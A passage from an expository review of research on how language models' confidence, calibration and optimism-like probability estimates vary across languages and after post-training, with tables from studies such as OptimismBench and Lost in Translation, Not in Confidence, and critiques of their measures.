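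This was the worst case, and the English-trained probe's ECE never went above 27 points with Qwen or with the other set of questions. But Kyriakou and colleagues found the same difference between ranking and calibration when they compared all pairs of languages. Ranking transferred best between similar languages, while calibration transferred best between languages in which the model was about equally accurate. A probe that learns what a typical right answer looks like in English also learns how common right answers are in English, and that rate is wrong for Japanese.

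The researchers also disabled a few neighboring layers at a time. Disabling the middle layers hurt the probe's performance most. Disabling later layers sometimes improved its performance in languages it wasn't trained on, probably because it had picked up details specific to its training language. This fits the idea that the middle layers are shared across languages, while the first and last layers are language-specific.

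The experiment shows that models contain a signal of correctness that works across languages, but not that they use this signal when they state their confidence, or that training in one language changes confidence in another. All six languages also have plenty of text online, so transfer to a language with little, such as Yoruba, could be much worse.

### Tuning a model and testing the languages left out

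The most direct evidence that confidence spreads from one language to others comes from *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that uses examples of good answers. The researchers tuned three small base models on examples in widely used languages. They then gave the models the same multiple-choice questions in 42 languages, many of them unlikely to appear in the examples.

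Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in every model after tuning. In Yoruba, which the tuning data did not include, confidence rose while accuracy stayed about the same. Each model was compared with itself before tuning, so the tuning must have caused the change.

But tuning does not always worsen calibration. On a second, harder test in 29 languages, the ECE of one model, Mistral-7B, fell from 15.0 points to about 13, and its accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points.

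The paper also tested a remedy called label smoothing. In ordinary training, the target is 100% for the answer in the example and 0% for everything else. The model's penalty, or loss, is:

loss = −Σ target × log(probability)

The sum runs over all the possible answers. When the target is 100%, the model can always reduce its loss by moving closer to complete certainty. Label smoothing takes a small share of the target, β, and divides it equally among all K possible answers. The right answer then has a target of 1 − β + β/K, and each wrong answer has a target of β/K. With four options and β = 0.1, these targets are 92.5% and 2.5%.

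Suppose a model raises its probability for the right answer from 92.5% to 99.7%. Under ordinary training its loss falls from 0.078 to 0.003, so training encourages the change. With label smoothing the loss rises from 0.349 to 0.521, so training discourages it. (A language model chooses among all possible next words, so in practice the smoothed share is spread over tens of thousands of them.)

The table shows average accuracy and ECE over the 42 languages for one of the collections of examples, called OpenHermes.

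| Model | Base model | After tuning | After tuning with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 32.6% right, ECE 5.1 | 37.2% right, ECE 31.7 | 37.0% right, ECE 4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.4% right, ECE 4.1 | 37.2% right, ECE 5.3 | 37.4% right, ECE 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% right, ECE 2.3 | 43.9% right, ECE 7.1 | 43.8% right, ECE 3.2 |

Label smoothing removed most of the damage to calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Huang and colleagues applied it only to the tuning examples, but it also improved calibration in languages missing from those examples, so its benefits spread between languages much as the problem does. Because label smoothing holds down confidence whether or not the model knows the answer, it suits overconfident models but could easily make an underconfident one worse.

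These experiments cover only one part of post-training and only small models. The damage to calibration also varied, from about 1 point of ECE in Mistral-7B to 27 in Gemma2-2B, so the size of the effect in one model is a poor predictor of its size in another.

### LLaMA3 and Aya

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a model whose average confidence differs greatly between languages. If confidence spread perfectly from one language to another, the average would be about the same in all of them. The study tested eight families of open models on human-translated multiple-choice questions, using one test in 15 languages and another in 122. It measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the option it chose.

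Meta post-trained LLaMA3 mainly in English, while Cohere built Aya to work well in many languages. On the 15-language test, LLaMA3's ECE was 4.6 points in English and averaged 23.1 in the other languages. Aya's was 20.7 in English and averaged 26.8 in the others.

Outside English these two figures are similar, but Aya was overconfident and LLaMA3 was underconfident. Across the whole test, Aya's average confidence was 77% and it got just under half the questions right, while LLaMA3's average confidence was 36% and it got about 43% right. Aya's results fit the idea that a model has the same bias in every language, but LLaMA3's don't, because it was well calibrated in English and underconfident in other languages.

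LLaMA3's exact ECE figures may be unreliable. In Chinese, it answered 23% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 42 points. But its Brier score was 0.196, only slightly worse than the 0.178 it would have scored by always stating 23% confidence. Under the usual definition of ECE, those two scores are compatible only if its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones extremely well, and by the paper's own measure it did so no better than chance. The Brier scores suggest a smaller gap between languages, averaging 0.18 in English and 0.23 in the others. The direction of the miscalibration is more reliable because it depends on average confidence and accuracy.

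LLaMA3's underconfidence also seems to depend on the task. When it worked through math problems in Bengali, it got 18% right, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 69 points by one standard measure of confidence. Underconfidence can account for at most 18 of those points, because confidence can't go below zero. The rest must be overconfidence, so the same model can be underconfident outside English when it picks an answer from a list and very overconfident when it writes out its own.

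Training on more languages seems to narrow the calibration gap between English and other languages. The gap in expected calibration error (ECE) was 5.5 points in Qwen2.5, whose training text covered 29 languages, and 1.6 points in Qwen3, whose text covered 119. Qwen3 was also trained on twice as much text, so the number of languages may not be the only reason for the smaller gap.

### Reading confidence from earlier layers

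The researchers then looked for where in the model calibration goes wrong. A model normally converts only its last layer's output into word probabilities. They applied the same conversion to every earlier layer and recorded the probability each one gave to the model's final answer.

In English, calibration improved through the last layer. In nearly all other languages, it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3, and then got worse. Averaging the better layers, chosen separately for each language, cut LLaMA3's average expected calibration error (ECE) on new questions from 22.4 to 6.0 points and Aya's from 24.4 to 11.4. The method doesn't require retraining, but it does require identifying the question's language and having a small set of marked answers in that language.

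*Beyond the Final Layer* interprets this as a sign that English-centered training specializes the last layers for English. That would help explain why LLaMA3's good calibration in English did not carry over to other languages. The evidence is only suggestive. It would be much more convincing if the late decline appeared in a chat model but not in its base model, because that would show that post-training was responsible.

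The helpful layers are also later than the middle layers that mattered most in *Shared Doubt*. This may be partly because the final conversion step works better on layers near the end, whereas a probe can be trained on any layer. But both studies find that models contain better information about their own correctness than their final probabilities reflect.

### Do reward models carry the habit across?

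English preferences could also affect other languages through reward models. Developers often lack human ratings in a given language, and *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) showed that a reward model trained in one language can be used successfully to train a language model in another.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, found that English ratings can work better than ratings in the target language. They trained some reward models on 86,000 pairs of answers in English, and others on machine translations of the same pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. The English-trained models were more accurate in all four languages, by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average. On ordinary chat in Chinese, however, they were 11 to 14 points less accurate. The researchers attribute the overall advantage to English training disturbing the underlying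 model's shared representations least, though errors in the translated training data may also have contributed.

Other work finds larger losses outside English. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 languages with English and found that reward models that output a score lost more than 8% of their accuracy on average, while chat models acting as judges lost about 3%. Some systems also preferred a different answer when the same pair appeared in another language. *CroCo* (2026) reports that newer reward models do better on this test.

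Reward models can also rank answers consistently across languages and still give the same content different scores. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compared how four reward models and four chat models acting as judges scored the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Both kinds tended to give higher scores in languages with less text online. For example, one reward model scored a poor answer about free speech at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, although it correctly preferred a better answer in both languages.

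Adding the same bonus to every Ukrainian answer's score would not by itself teach a model to sound more confident in Ukrainian, because it would not change which of two Ukrainian answers scores higher. The bonus would matter if a developer trained the model on every answer above a fixed score. With a threshold that accepted half of all answers, the share accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages, so many more weak answers could be accepted in some languages than in others.

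Mixing languages between a question and its answer can produce a different bias. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, kept each question in its original language and translated only the answers. Some reward models then favored English. This doesn't contradict the higher scores for Ukrainian, because there the question and answer were both in Ukrainian.

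No published study seems to have tested whether reward models treat confident wording the same way across languages. Fein and colleagues measured the penalty for "I'm not entirely sure" only in English. Given the research on transfer, an English-trained reward model probably penalizes hedges in other languages too, but the size of the penalty is unknown. A good test would add a hedge to the same answers in many languages, measure how much the score drops within each language, and compare the drops. Native speakers would need to choose the hedges, because a literal translation might sound much more doubtful than the English, or merely polite.

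### What to expect in other languages

If post-training makes a model overconfident in English, it will probably do the same in most other languages. Optimism may spread in a similar way, since Cho and Koshiyama found that one of Google's Gemini models leaned optimistic in all six languages they tested, though to different degrees. Confidence is probably least reliable in the languages where the model is least accurate, because training can raise confidence there without improving accuracy.

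The second prediction is more likely to hold than the first. LLaMA3 had the opposite error outside English, at least on multiple-choice questions. A model's wording could also vary more across languages than its probabilities do, because wording depends on the language-specific last layers. Rathi and colleagues found that models were overconfident in all five languages they studied but hedged more in Japanese than in English.

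## Optimism and pessimism in models' probability estimates

If post-training can make a model overconfident in languages its examples didn't cover, it might do the same with optimism. The largest test of this is OptimismBench, released by Cho and Koshiyama in July 2026, which asked models about the same everyday situations in six languages. They found that, on average, the choice of model affected scores more than the choice of language did, although a few models' scores changed a lot between languages. However, the scores don't quite measure optimism.

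### Asking about success and failure separately

Nobody knows the true chance that an imaginary student will pass an exam, so researchers can't check a model's estimate against it. Cho and Koshiyama get around this by asking about each situation twice, in separate conversations. For example, they describe a student who has attended most classes and reviewed the material but still finds some topics unfamiliar. In one conversation they ask for the probability that the student passes, and in the other they ask for the probability that the student doesn't. The two answers should add up to 100%.

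The researchers score each pair of answers with a measure they call Skew, in percentage points:

Skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so Skew is 72 − 80 = −8. If a model gives a clothing store's new online channel a 60% chance of becoming profitable and a 50% chance of not becoming profitable, the second answer implies a 50% chance of becoming profitable, so Skew is 60 − 50 = +10. A model's overall score is its average Skew across all the situations.

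Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. These labels are misleading, because the formula is equivalent to:

Skew = P(good) + P(bad) − 100

This version of Skew does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. A positive Skew means only that the two answers add up to more than 100%. If GPT-5.4 had given the student a 40% chance of failing instead of 20%, its estimates would have been more pessimistic, but its Skew would have risen from −8 to +12. A model that gave the student a 95% chance of passing and a 5% chance of failing would have a Skew of 0, even if only half of such students pass.

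In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and a candidate who is not a Democrat a 55% chance. These probabilities add up to 105%, when they should add up to 100%. The model's Skew is +5, and supporters of both parties would see its estimates as optimistic.

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) applies the same sum to claims and their opposites, and treats it as a test of whether a model's answers depend on wording. It is safer to read Skew this way too. Skew still matters in practice, because someone who asks a model with a positive Skew only about success will get better odds than someone who asks it only about failure.

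### Sixteen models in English

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 situations, ten each about studying, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and work projects. They asked sixteen models from eight companies every question five to ten times. They left out answers of exactly 50%, which some models gave often, but including them would have changed no model's score by more than 1.3 points.

Fourteen of the sixteen models had a positive Skew, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had negative scores. The scores barely changed when the researchers varied the randomness of the answers or described the person in the situation as the user or the user's friend.

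Fifteen control items stated the odds, such as a graduate program that admits 25% of its applicants. Every model repeated the stated figure when asked about the good outcome and gave 100% minus that figure for the bad one, so Skew was zero. The models could therefore do the subtraction, and the inconsistency appears when a model has to estimate a probability itself, separately for each question.

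Cho and Koshiyama also report the average answers to the two kinds of question for six models. The last column of the table shows the mean of the chance of success that a model gave directly and the chance of success implied by its answer about failure.

| Model | P(good) | P(bad) | Skew | Chance of success from both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
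| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

Haiku and Gemini Pro count as optimists on Skew only because they gave bad outcomes a high probability. When both answers are combined, the estimated chance of success from Sonnet, the supposed pessimist, is about as high as theirs. The six models differ by about 21 points in Skew, but their combined estimates of the chance of success differ by only 5 points.

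Even the last column can't show which models are too optimistic, because the situations are invented and have no outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama describe Sonnet's estimates of bad outcomes as nearly accurate, but this means only that the estimates average close to 50%, and we can't assume that half of these invented projects would fail.

One plausible reason a model would overrate both success and failure is that asking about either outcome makes it more likely to generate ways that outcome could happen. The form of the question certainly matters. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that rephrasing questions to call for a yes or no significantly changed the answers of five models in English, German and Polish.

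### What post-training does to Skew

To find out where Skew comes from, Cho and Koshiyama tested eleven base models and their chat versions in English. As in the earlier comparisons of confidence, any large difference within a pair most likely comes from post-training.

| Model | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
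| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered Skew in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. Skew ended up closer to zero in only five of the eleven pairs, so post-training did not generally make the answers more consistent. The sum of Qwen3-14B's two answers fell from 116% to almost exactly 100%, while Gemma's rose from 82% to 136%.

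The consistent direction within each family is good evidence that a developer's methods matter, and the changes are too large to dismiss as noise. The number of models that moved the same way is weaker evidence. If each model were equally likely to move up or down, all five in a group of five would move the same way one time in 16, and all four in a group of four one time in eight. Models in the same family also share much of their post-training, so they are not really separate tests.

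The base models' scores may be unreliable because the test came with about 1,000 tokens of instructions (a token is a word or part of a word), and base models aren't trained to follow instructions. The base version of Mistral-Small gave a usable answer only 11% of the time, and the two larger Llama base models about 60% of the time. A weak model may also tend to give the same number whatever the question. A model that always answered 33% would have a Skew of −34, almost exactly the score of the smallest Llama base model, even though its answers would show neither optimism nor pessimism. Part of the smallest Llama model's 41-point change could therefore come from learning to understand the question.

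Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Qwen's developers put more weight on truthfulness when rewarding answers and Llama's put more on helpfulness, but they didn't test this hypothesis. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and chat models on whether they put social norms or personal preferences first, and also found that post-training moved model families in different directions. Llama and Qwen moved toward preferences, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved toward norms. So the effects of post-training depend on the family, but the direction a family moves on one measure may not predict its direction on another.

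The eleven pairs can't show whether post-training has the same effect on Skew in Korean or Arabic. The nearest evidence concerns attitudes to China. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) asked seven pairs of base and post-trained models about geopolitics in English and Chinese. Switching to Chinese made five of the seven post-trained models more favorable to China, but its average effect was not reliably larger on the post-trained models than on their base models.

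### Seventeen models in six languages

Cho and Koshiyama translated the situations and instructions into Korean, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Russian, and tested seventeen models in all six languages. The table shows six of the models.

| Language | Mistral Small | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.4 | GLM-4.5-Air | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average of all 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +9.6 | +10.3 | +13.1 | +10.0 | +5.0 | −7.7 | +6.7 |
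| Korean | +15.6 | +14.6 | +10.3 | +9.0 | +2.0 | −8.2 | +6.5 |
| Chinese | +20.1 | +15.4 | +7.2 | +11.5 | +9.1 | −8.5 | +7.4 |
| Spanish | +15.2 | +15.0 | +13.6 | +11.1 | +7.1 | −9.1 | +8.0 |
| Arabic | +15.0 | +14.0 | +12.4 | +11.2 | +4.9 | −8.7 | +7.5 |
| Russian | +17.0 | +13.4 | +15.4 | +10.3 | +8.6 | −7.8 | +8.1 |

The averages for the six languages are very close, ranging from +6.5 to +8.1 in the paper's table. The paper's text gives the range as +5.0 to +6.4, but the table is more reliable because its figures match the averages of the seventeen models' individual scores.

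Scores typically lie 7.2 points from their average (the standard deviation) between models in the same language, and 1.5 points between languages in the same model. Cho and Koshiyama divide the first figure by the second and call the result, 4.7, a ratio of variances. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the ratio of variances is actually about 22, and their conclusion is stronger than they suggest, at least for this set of models. Anthropic's two negative scores account for part of the spread between models. Without Opus and Sonnet, the standard deviation between models in English falls from about 6.7 points to 4.8, still much larger than 1.5.

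Each model's Skew had the same sign in every language. Fourteen of the sixteen models had a positive Skew, and the other two, Opus and Sonnet, had a negative one. Qwen3-32B, which was not one of the sixteen, also had a negative Skew in every language.

Ten of the seventeen models scored higher in Chinese than in English and seven scored lower. These changes partly offset each other, so the average rose by only 0.7 points, although the typical model moved by 2.9 points in one direction or the other. Mistral Small's Skew rose from +9.6 to +20.1, while Llama 3.3's fell from +13.1 to +7.2.

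Mistral Small looks more consistent than Llama by 3.5 points in English, but Llama looks more consistent by almost 13 points in Chinese. Llama's Skew is tied for second highest of the seventeen models in English but ranks thirteenth in Chinese.

Chance is unlikely to explain these two changes. The 95% confidence interval in English is +6.6 to +12.6 for Mistral Small and +10.6 to +15.6 for Llama, and each model's Chinese score falls well outside its interval. For GPT-5.4 and Sonnet, all six scores lie within the model's confidence interval for English, so there is little reason to think that language affects their Skew.

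Sonnet, Haiku and Gemini Flash 3 were also tested on other rules of probability in ten languages. One rule is that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is on its own. The models broke it in 0 to 15% of cases, depending on the model and language. Another is that an estimate should keep moving in the same direction as evidence on one side gets stronger. The models broke this rule in 26 to 47% of cases, and did badly in every language. Inconsistency in general, and not only Skew, seems to depend mostly on the model rather than the language.

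### Comparison with people

These results don't resemble the differences between people described earlier. The average Skew is slightly lower in Korean than in English and slightly higher in Chinese, so there is no sign of general East Asian modesty. Peter Dodds and colleagues reported in 2014 that positive words are more common in human writing in some languages than in others. Cho and Koshiyama also note that models do not follow this pattern.

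The best-known human finding concerns Canada and Japan, but the six-language comparison doesn't include Japanese. Cho and Koshiyama also translated the situations into Japanese, German, French and Hindi, but kept those results separate because they had left the instructions in English.

Nobody has given the 60 situations to people, who might also have a positive Skew, perhaps a larger one than the models'. Human studies of optimism usually ask people about their own futures, while these questions concern a stranger's. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites an experiment by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 58.5% of people's probability judgments broke a rule of probability, compared with 18.8% of GPT-5's.

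A proper comparison would give people and models the same information. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) does this for chief financial officers in the United States. For every answer in a quarterly survey, a model made its own forecast from a profile of the same firm and, where available, the same person's earlier answers. Repeating this in Canada and Japan, with the model working in each country's language, would show whether the gap between Canadians and Japanese people also appears in the model.

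### Reasons the test could understate the effect of language

Cho and Koshiyama avoided institutions, holidays and customs specific to one region. This makes the translations more natural but removes the material most likely to reveal cultural differences. A question about whether a son will take over the family business might show a larger effect of language than one about whether someone will sell a bicycle.

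They also replaced situations on which the models gave very similar answers, because they judged these not ambiguous enough. Choosing questions on which models disagree tends to increase the measured differences between models. They didn't select for disagreement between languages in the same way, so the ratio of 4.7 is probably somewhat too high, though it's hard to say by how much.

Skew also misses differences in optimism that raise one answer and lower the other by the same amount. Suppose a model gives a new restaurant a 50% chance of success and a 50% chance of failure in English, but 70% and 30% in Spanish. The model is far more optimistic in Spanish, yet its Skew is 0 in both languages. The same property makes Skew fairly robust to clumsy translation, because a Spanish version that makes the restaurant sound more promising should raise the chance of success and lower the chance of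 failure. This property doesn't help if the translation changes only one question, for instance by turning "is not profitable" into something closer to "fails". Cho and Koshiyama have released all the responses, so anyone could run a better test of optimism by comparing the average chance of success between languages, as in the last column of the table of six models above.

Tests on more contentious subjects have found larger effects. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) asked about tensions between the United States and China, and every model gave answers more favorable to China in Mandarin than in English. Portuguese shifted answers in the same direction, but only one-seventh as much, so the effect was mostly specific to Mandarin rather than a result of switching from English. On OptimismBench, by contrast, using Chinese raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

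*Do frontier LLMs still express different values* had four of the same models rate subjects such as abortion and religion. The standard deviation across languages averaged 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Opus 4.6, whereas their Skew varied by about 0.9 points. This comparison exaggerates the difference because Skew is an average over 60 situations, which cancels out much of the random variation. Still, a stable Skew does not mean that a model gives the same answers in every language.

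Models' votes on Swiss referendums also varied by language much more for some models than for others. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models in Switzerland's four national languages how they would vote on the same proposals. GPT-5.4 voted yes on 46 to 48% of them in every language. Llama voted yes on 54% in French and 94% in Italian. Mistral voted yes on 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer many of the Romansh questions. Votes aren't probabilities, but a model that says yes more readily in one language may also give higher probabilities in that language to whatever event a question asks about. This could partly explain why Mistral and Llama models had some of the least stable Skews.

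### When models recommend instead of estimating

Cho and Koshiyama gave seven of the models ten situations that called for a recommendation. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly it would recommend an action, such as approving a plan for bike lanes, and separately rated the alternative, such as postponing the plan for further study. The researchers then applied the Skew formula to the two ratings.

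All seven models had a positive Skew when estimating probabilities. When making recommendations, six had a negative Skew, from −13.2 for GLM-4.5-Air to −69.6 for Llama 3.3, while Mistral Large had a Skew of +5.5. Cho and Koshiyama interpret the negative Skew as caution, and conclude that one should test a model on the task it will be used for.

The advice is sound, but the reversal is weaker evidence about optimism than it seems. Llama's score means that its two ratings added up to only about 30 on average, so it recommended neither course strongly. The score would be the same whether it favored action or inaction. Ratings of two options also need not add up to 100, because a sensible adviser can dislike both.

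The same goes for a third task, in which the models rated how significant the opportunities and the risks were in each situation. All seven scored between +16.2 and +42.3, which the paper calls optimistic. But a model gets a positive score if it rates both as significant, and a higher one if it rates the risks as more significant.

Better evidence that the direction of a bias depends on the task comes from medicine. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models estimated a patient's risk and then received new evidence. Signs that the patient was getting worse changed the estimate more than equally strong signs of improvement. The difference was 4.8 points for subtle evidence, 12.1 for moderate evidence and 19.7 for strong evidence. The asymmetry remained when the researchers checked whether the estimates simply had more room to rise than to fall.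 Unlike Skew, this measure distinguishes good news from bad, and it shows a tilt toward bad news.

### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the six-language comparison, and companies have replaced many of the models it tested. Research on newer models suggests that they still contradict themselves, to a degree that depends on how researchers question them.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% in Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model from Alibaba. The total was off by 29.3 points when the researchers used the model's next-word probabilities, and by 12.2 points when they used the numbers it stated in its answers. OptimismBench uses stated numbers, so a study that used next-word probabilities could find a much larger Skew in the same model.

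Jhang ran a series of experiments on current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One experiment asked models to give several estimates and weight each by its likelihood. This widened the gap between answers to differently framed versions of the same question by 3.9 points, compared with asking for several estimates without weights. A more elaborate answer format therefore doesn't guarantee a less biased answer, and researchers who compare languages should use the same format for each.

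### Forecasts of real events

Contradictions are common in real forecasts. According to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), they are to be expected when a model answers related questions separately, because nothing makes it reconcile the answers. In one example from *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave China a 35% chance of blockading or quarantining Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance of not doing so. The paper's examples were chosen to illustrate contradictions, so they don't show how large a typical one is.

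Forecasts of real events, unlike those of invented ones, can eventually be checked against outcomes. *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) used such forecasts to compare an American model, ChatGPT 4.1, with a Chinese one, DeepSeek R1. Both models forecast the share price and earnings of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, for a date about six months after the end of their training data. The main experiment used English prompts. Each model's average in the table is calculated from the overall average and the gap between the two models.

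| | Actual average | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price (RMB) | 19.28 | about 22.0 | about 19.6 |
| Earnings per share (RMB) | about 0.59 | about 1.17 | about 0.77 |

ChatGPT was too optimistic about both prices and earnings. Its average price estimate was about 14% too high, and its earnings forecasts were about twice the real figure. DeepSeek's price estimates were nearly right on average, but it was also too optimistic about earnings.

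The researchers then repeated the experiment with prompts in Mandarin. The gap between the two models shrank from 2.42 to 1.52 RMB for share prices and from 0.40 to 0.25 RMB for earnings. Most of the gap remained, much as on OptimismBench. The gap alone can't show whether ChatGPT became less optimistic in Mandarin or DeepSeek became more optimistic.

Cao and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's more optimistic forecasts to news missing from American media, not to post-training. Over two years, the average company in their sample had 27 articles in Chinese media but fewer than two in American media, and the Chinese coverage was more negative. When they gave ChatGPT and DeepSeek summaries of the Chinese news, ChatGPT's forecasts fell, DeepSeek's hardly changed, and the gap between them disappeared. Where American media had missed mainly good news about a company, ChatGPT's forecasts tended to be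 more pessimistic than DeepSeek's.

They also invented 100 companies with Chinese-sounding names, which neither model could know anything about, and found no significant difference between the models' forecasts. This is weaker evidence against a role for post-training than the news experiment, because 100 companies is a small sample next to 4,978. The news experiment is persuasive because it changed only the information in the prompt.

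This doesn't contradict the evidence from base and chat models. The situations in OptimismBench include all the information the model is supposed to use, so differences in knowledge matter less and habits from post-training matter more. For a real company in Shenzhen, the text the model was trained on may matter most. That text might also explain the effect of Mandarin, if a Chinese prompt helps a model recall what it learned from Chinese sources, but the experiment did not test this.

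The main forecasts covered nearly 5,000 companies, but all were for December 31, 2024, so one swing in the Chinese stock market before that day could have made thousands of them too high or too low at once. This affects the estimate of each model's optimism more than the gap between the models, since both forecast the same market. A stronger test would cover events on many dates and in several countries, put each question to the same model in every language, and ask about both the good outcome and the bad one.

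## Whether stated probabilities track accuracy in every language

Factual and multiple-choice questions have correct answers, so researchers can compare a model's confidence with its accuracy in each language. Models are usually less accurate outside English. In the largest study of models that give a probability for each option, confidence fell only about half as far as accuracy. The models were therefore more overconfident in other languages, but much of the increase may come from weaker knowledge in those languages rather than a change in how the models assign confidence.

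### Twenty-five decision models in fourteen languages

A decision model is a language model that developers have tuned to choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. A company might use one to sort customer messages or block harmful requests, with software acting directly on the probabilities. Decision models express confidence through these numbers rather than in written sentences, and results for them may not carry over to chat assistants like ChatGPT.

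Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 of the 27 top-ranked open models from a leaderboard whose public tests are all in English. They compared results on the same questions across languages, so differences in subject can't explain a drop in accuracy, though poor translation could. The test had 1,880 items in English and 23,746 matching versions in 13 other languages, on tasks ranging from school subjects and logic to spotting toxic text.

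Their main measure is the confidence gap:

confidence gap = change in confidence − change in accuracy

Both changes are from English to the other language, in percentage points. In Tamil, accuracy was 7.8 points lower than in English and confidence was 5.0 points lower, so the gap is −5.0 − (−7.8) = +2.8. On average over the 13 languages, accuracy fell by 3.5 points and confidence by 1.8, which gives +1.7. (The paper prints +2.7 and +1.6, apparently because it rounds after subtracting.)

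A gap of zero means that confidence fell as much as accuracy did, not that the model is well calibrated. A model that is 10 points overconfident in English and has a gap of zero is also 10 points overconfident in the other language. In this study, confidence in English was on average only 0.4 points above accuracy, although individual models ranged from 6.4 points below to 5.7 points above.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Confidence gap | Accuracy of answers accepted at the English threshold |
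|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | +2.7 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | +3.5 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | +2.7 | 91.8% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | +2.0 | 91.3% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | +2.3 | 92.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | +1.2 | 93.1% |
| Russian | −2.0 | −0.8 | +1.3 | 93.4% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.8 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 | 93.8% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | +1.6 | 92.6% |

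The gap was positive in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language, and it was generally larger where accuracy fell further. The gap in Chinese was about the same as in Russian, where the models lost a similar amount of accuracy, so there is no sign of the extra overconfidence that psychologists have found among Chinese participants. The test did not include Japanese.

The gap also depends on the task. On reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points. On subject knowledge, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3. On safety tasks, such as recognizing harmful requests, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3, and the gap in Swahili reached 11.6 points. The overall figures are probably too low, since a language model translated about a fifth of the non-English items and models seem to do better on such translations than on human ones.

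### Why an English threshold lets through more errors in Tamil

Many systems use selective answering, in which software accepts a model's answer only if the model's confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the software passes the question to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of answers the software accepts.

For each model, Du and colleagues found the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, then applied it unchanged to the other languages. On the English versions of the Tamil items, about 86% of answers passed the threshold, and 5% of those were wrong. In Tamil, 80% passed, and 10% of those were wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, that is about 43 wrong answers accepted in English and 80 in Tamil.

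Part of the reason is that confidence doesn't fall enough to match the drop in accuracy. If answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time in English but 80% of the time in Tamil, a threshold of 90% lets them through in both languages. Confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil, which moving the threshold can't fix. For a right and a wrong answer picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 89.5% of the time in English and 85.3% of the time in Tamil. Getting back to 95% accuracy in Tamil required rejecting so many answers that coverage fell to 60%.

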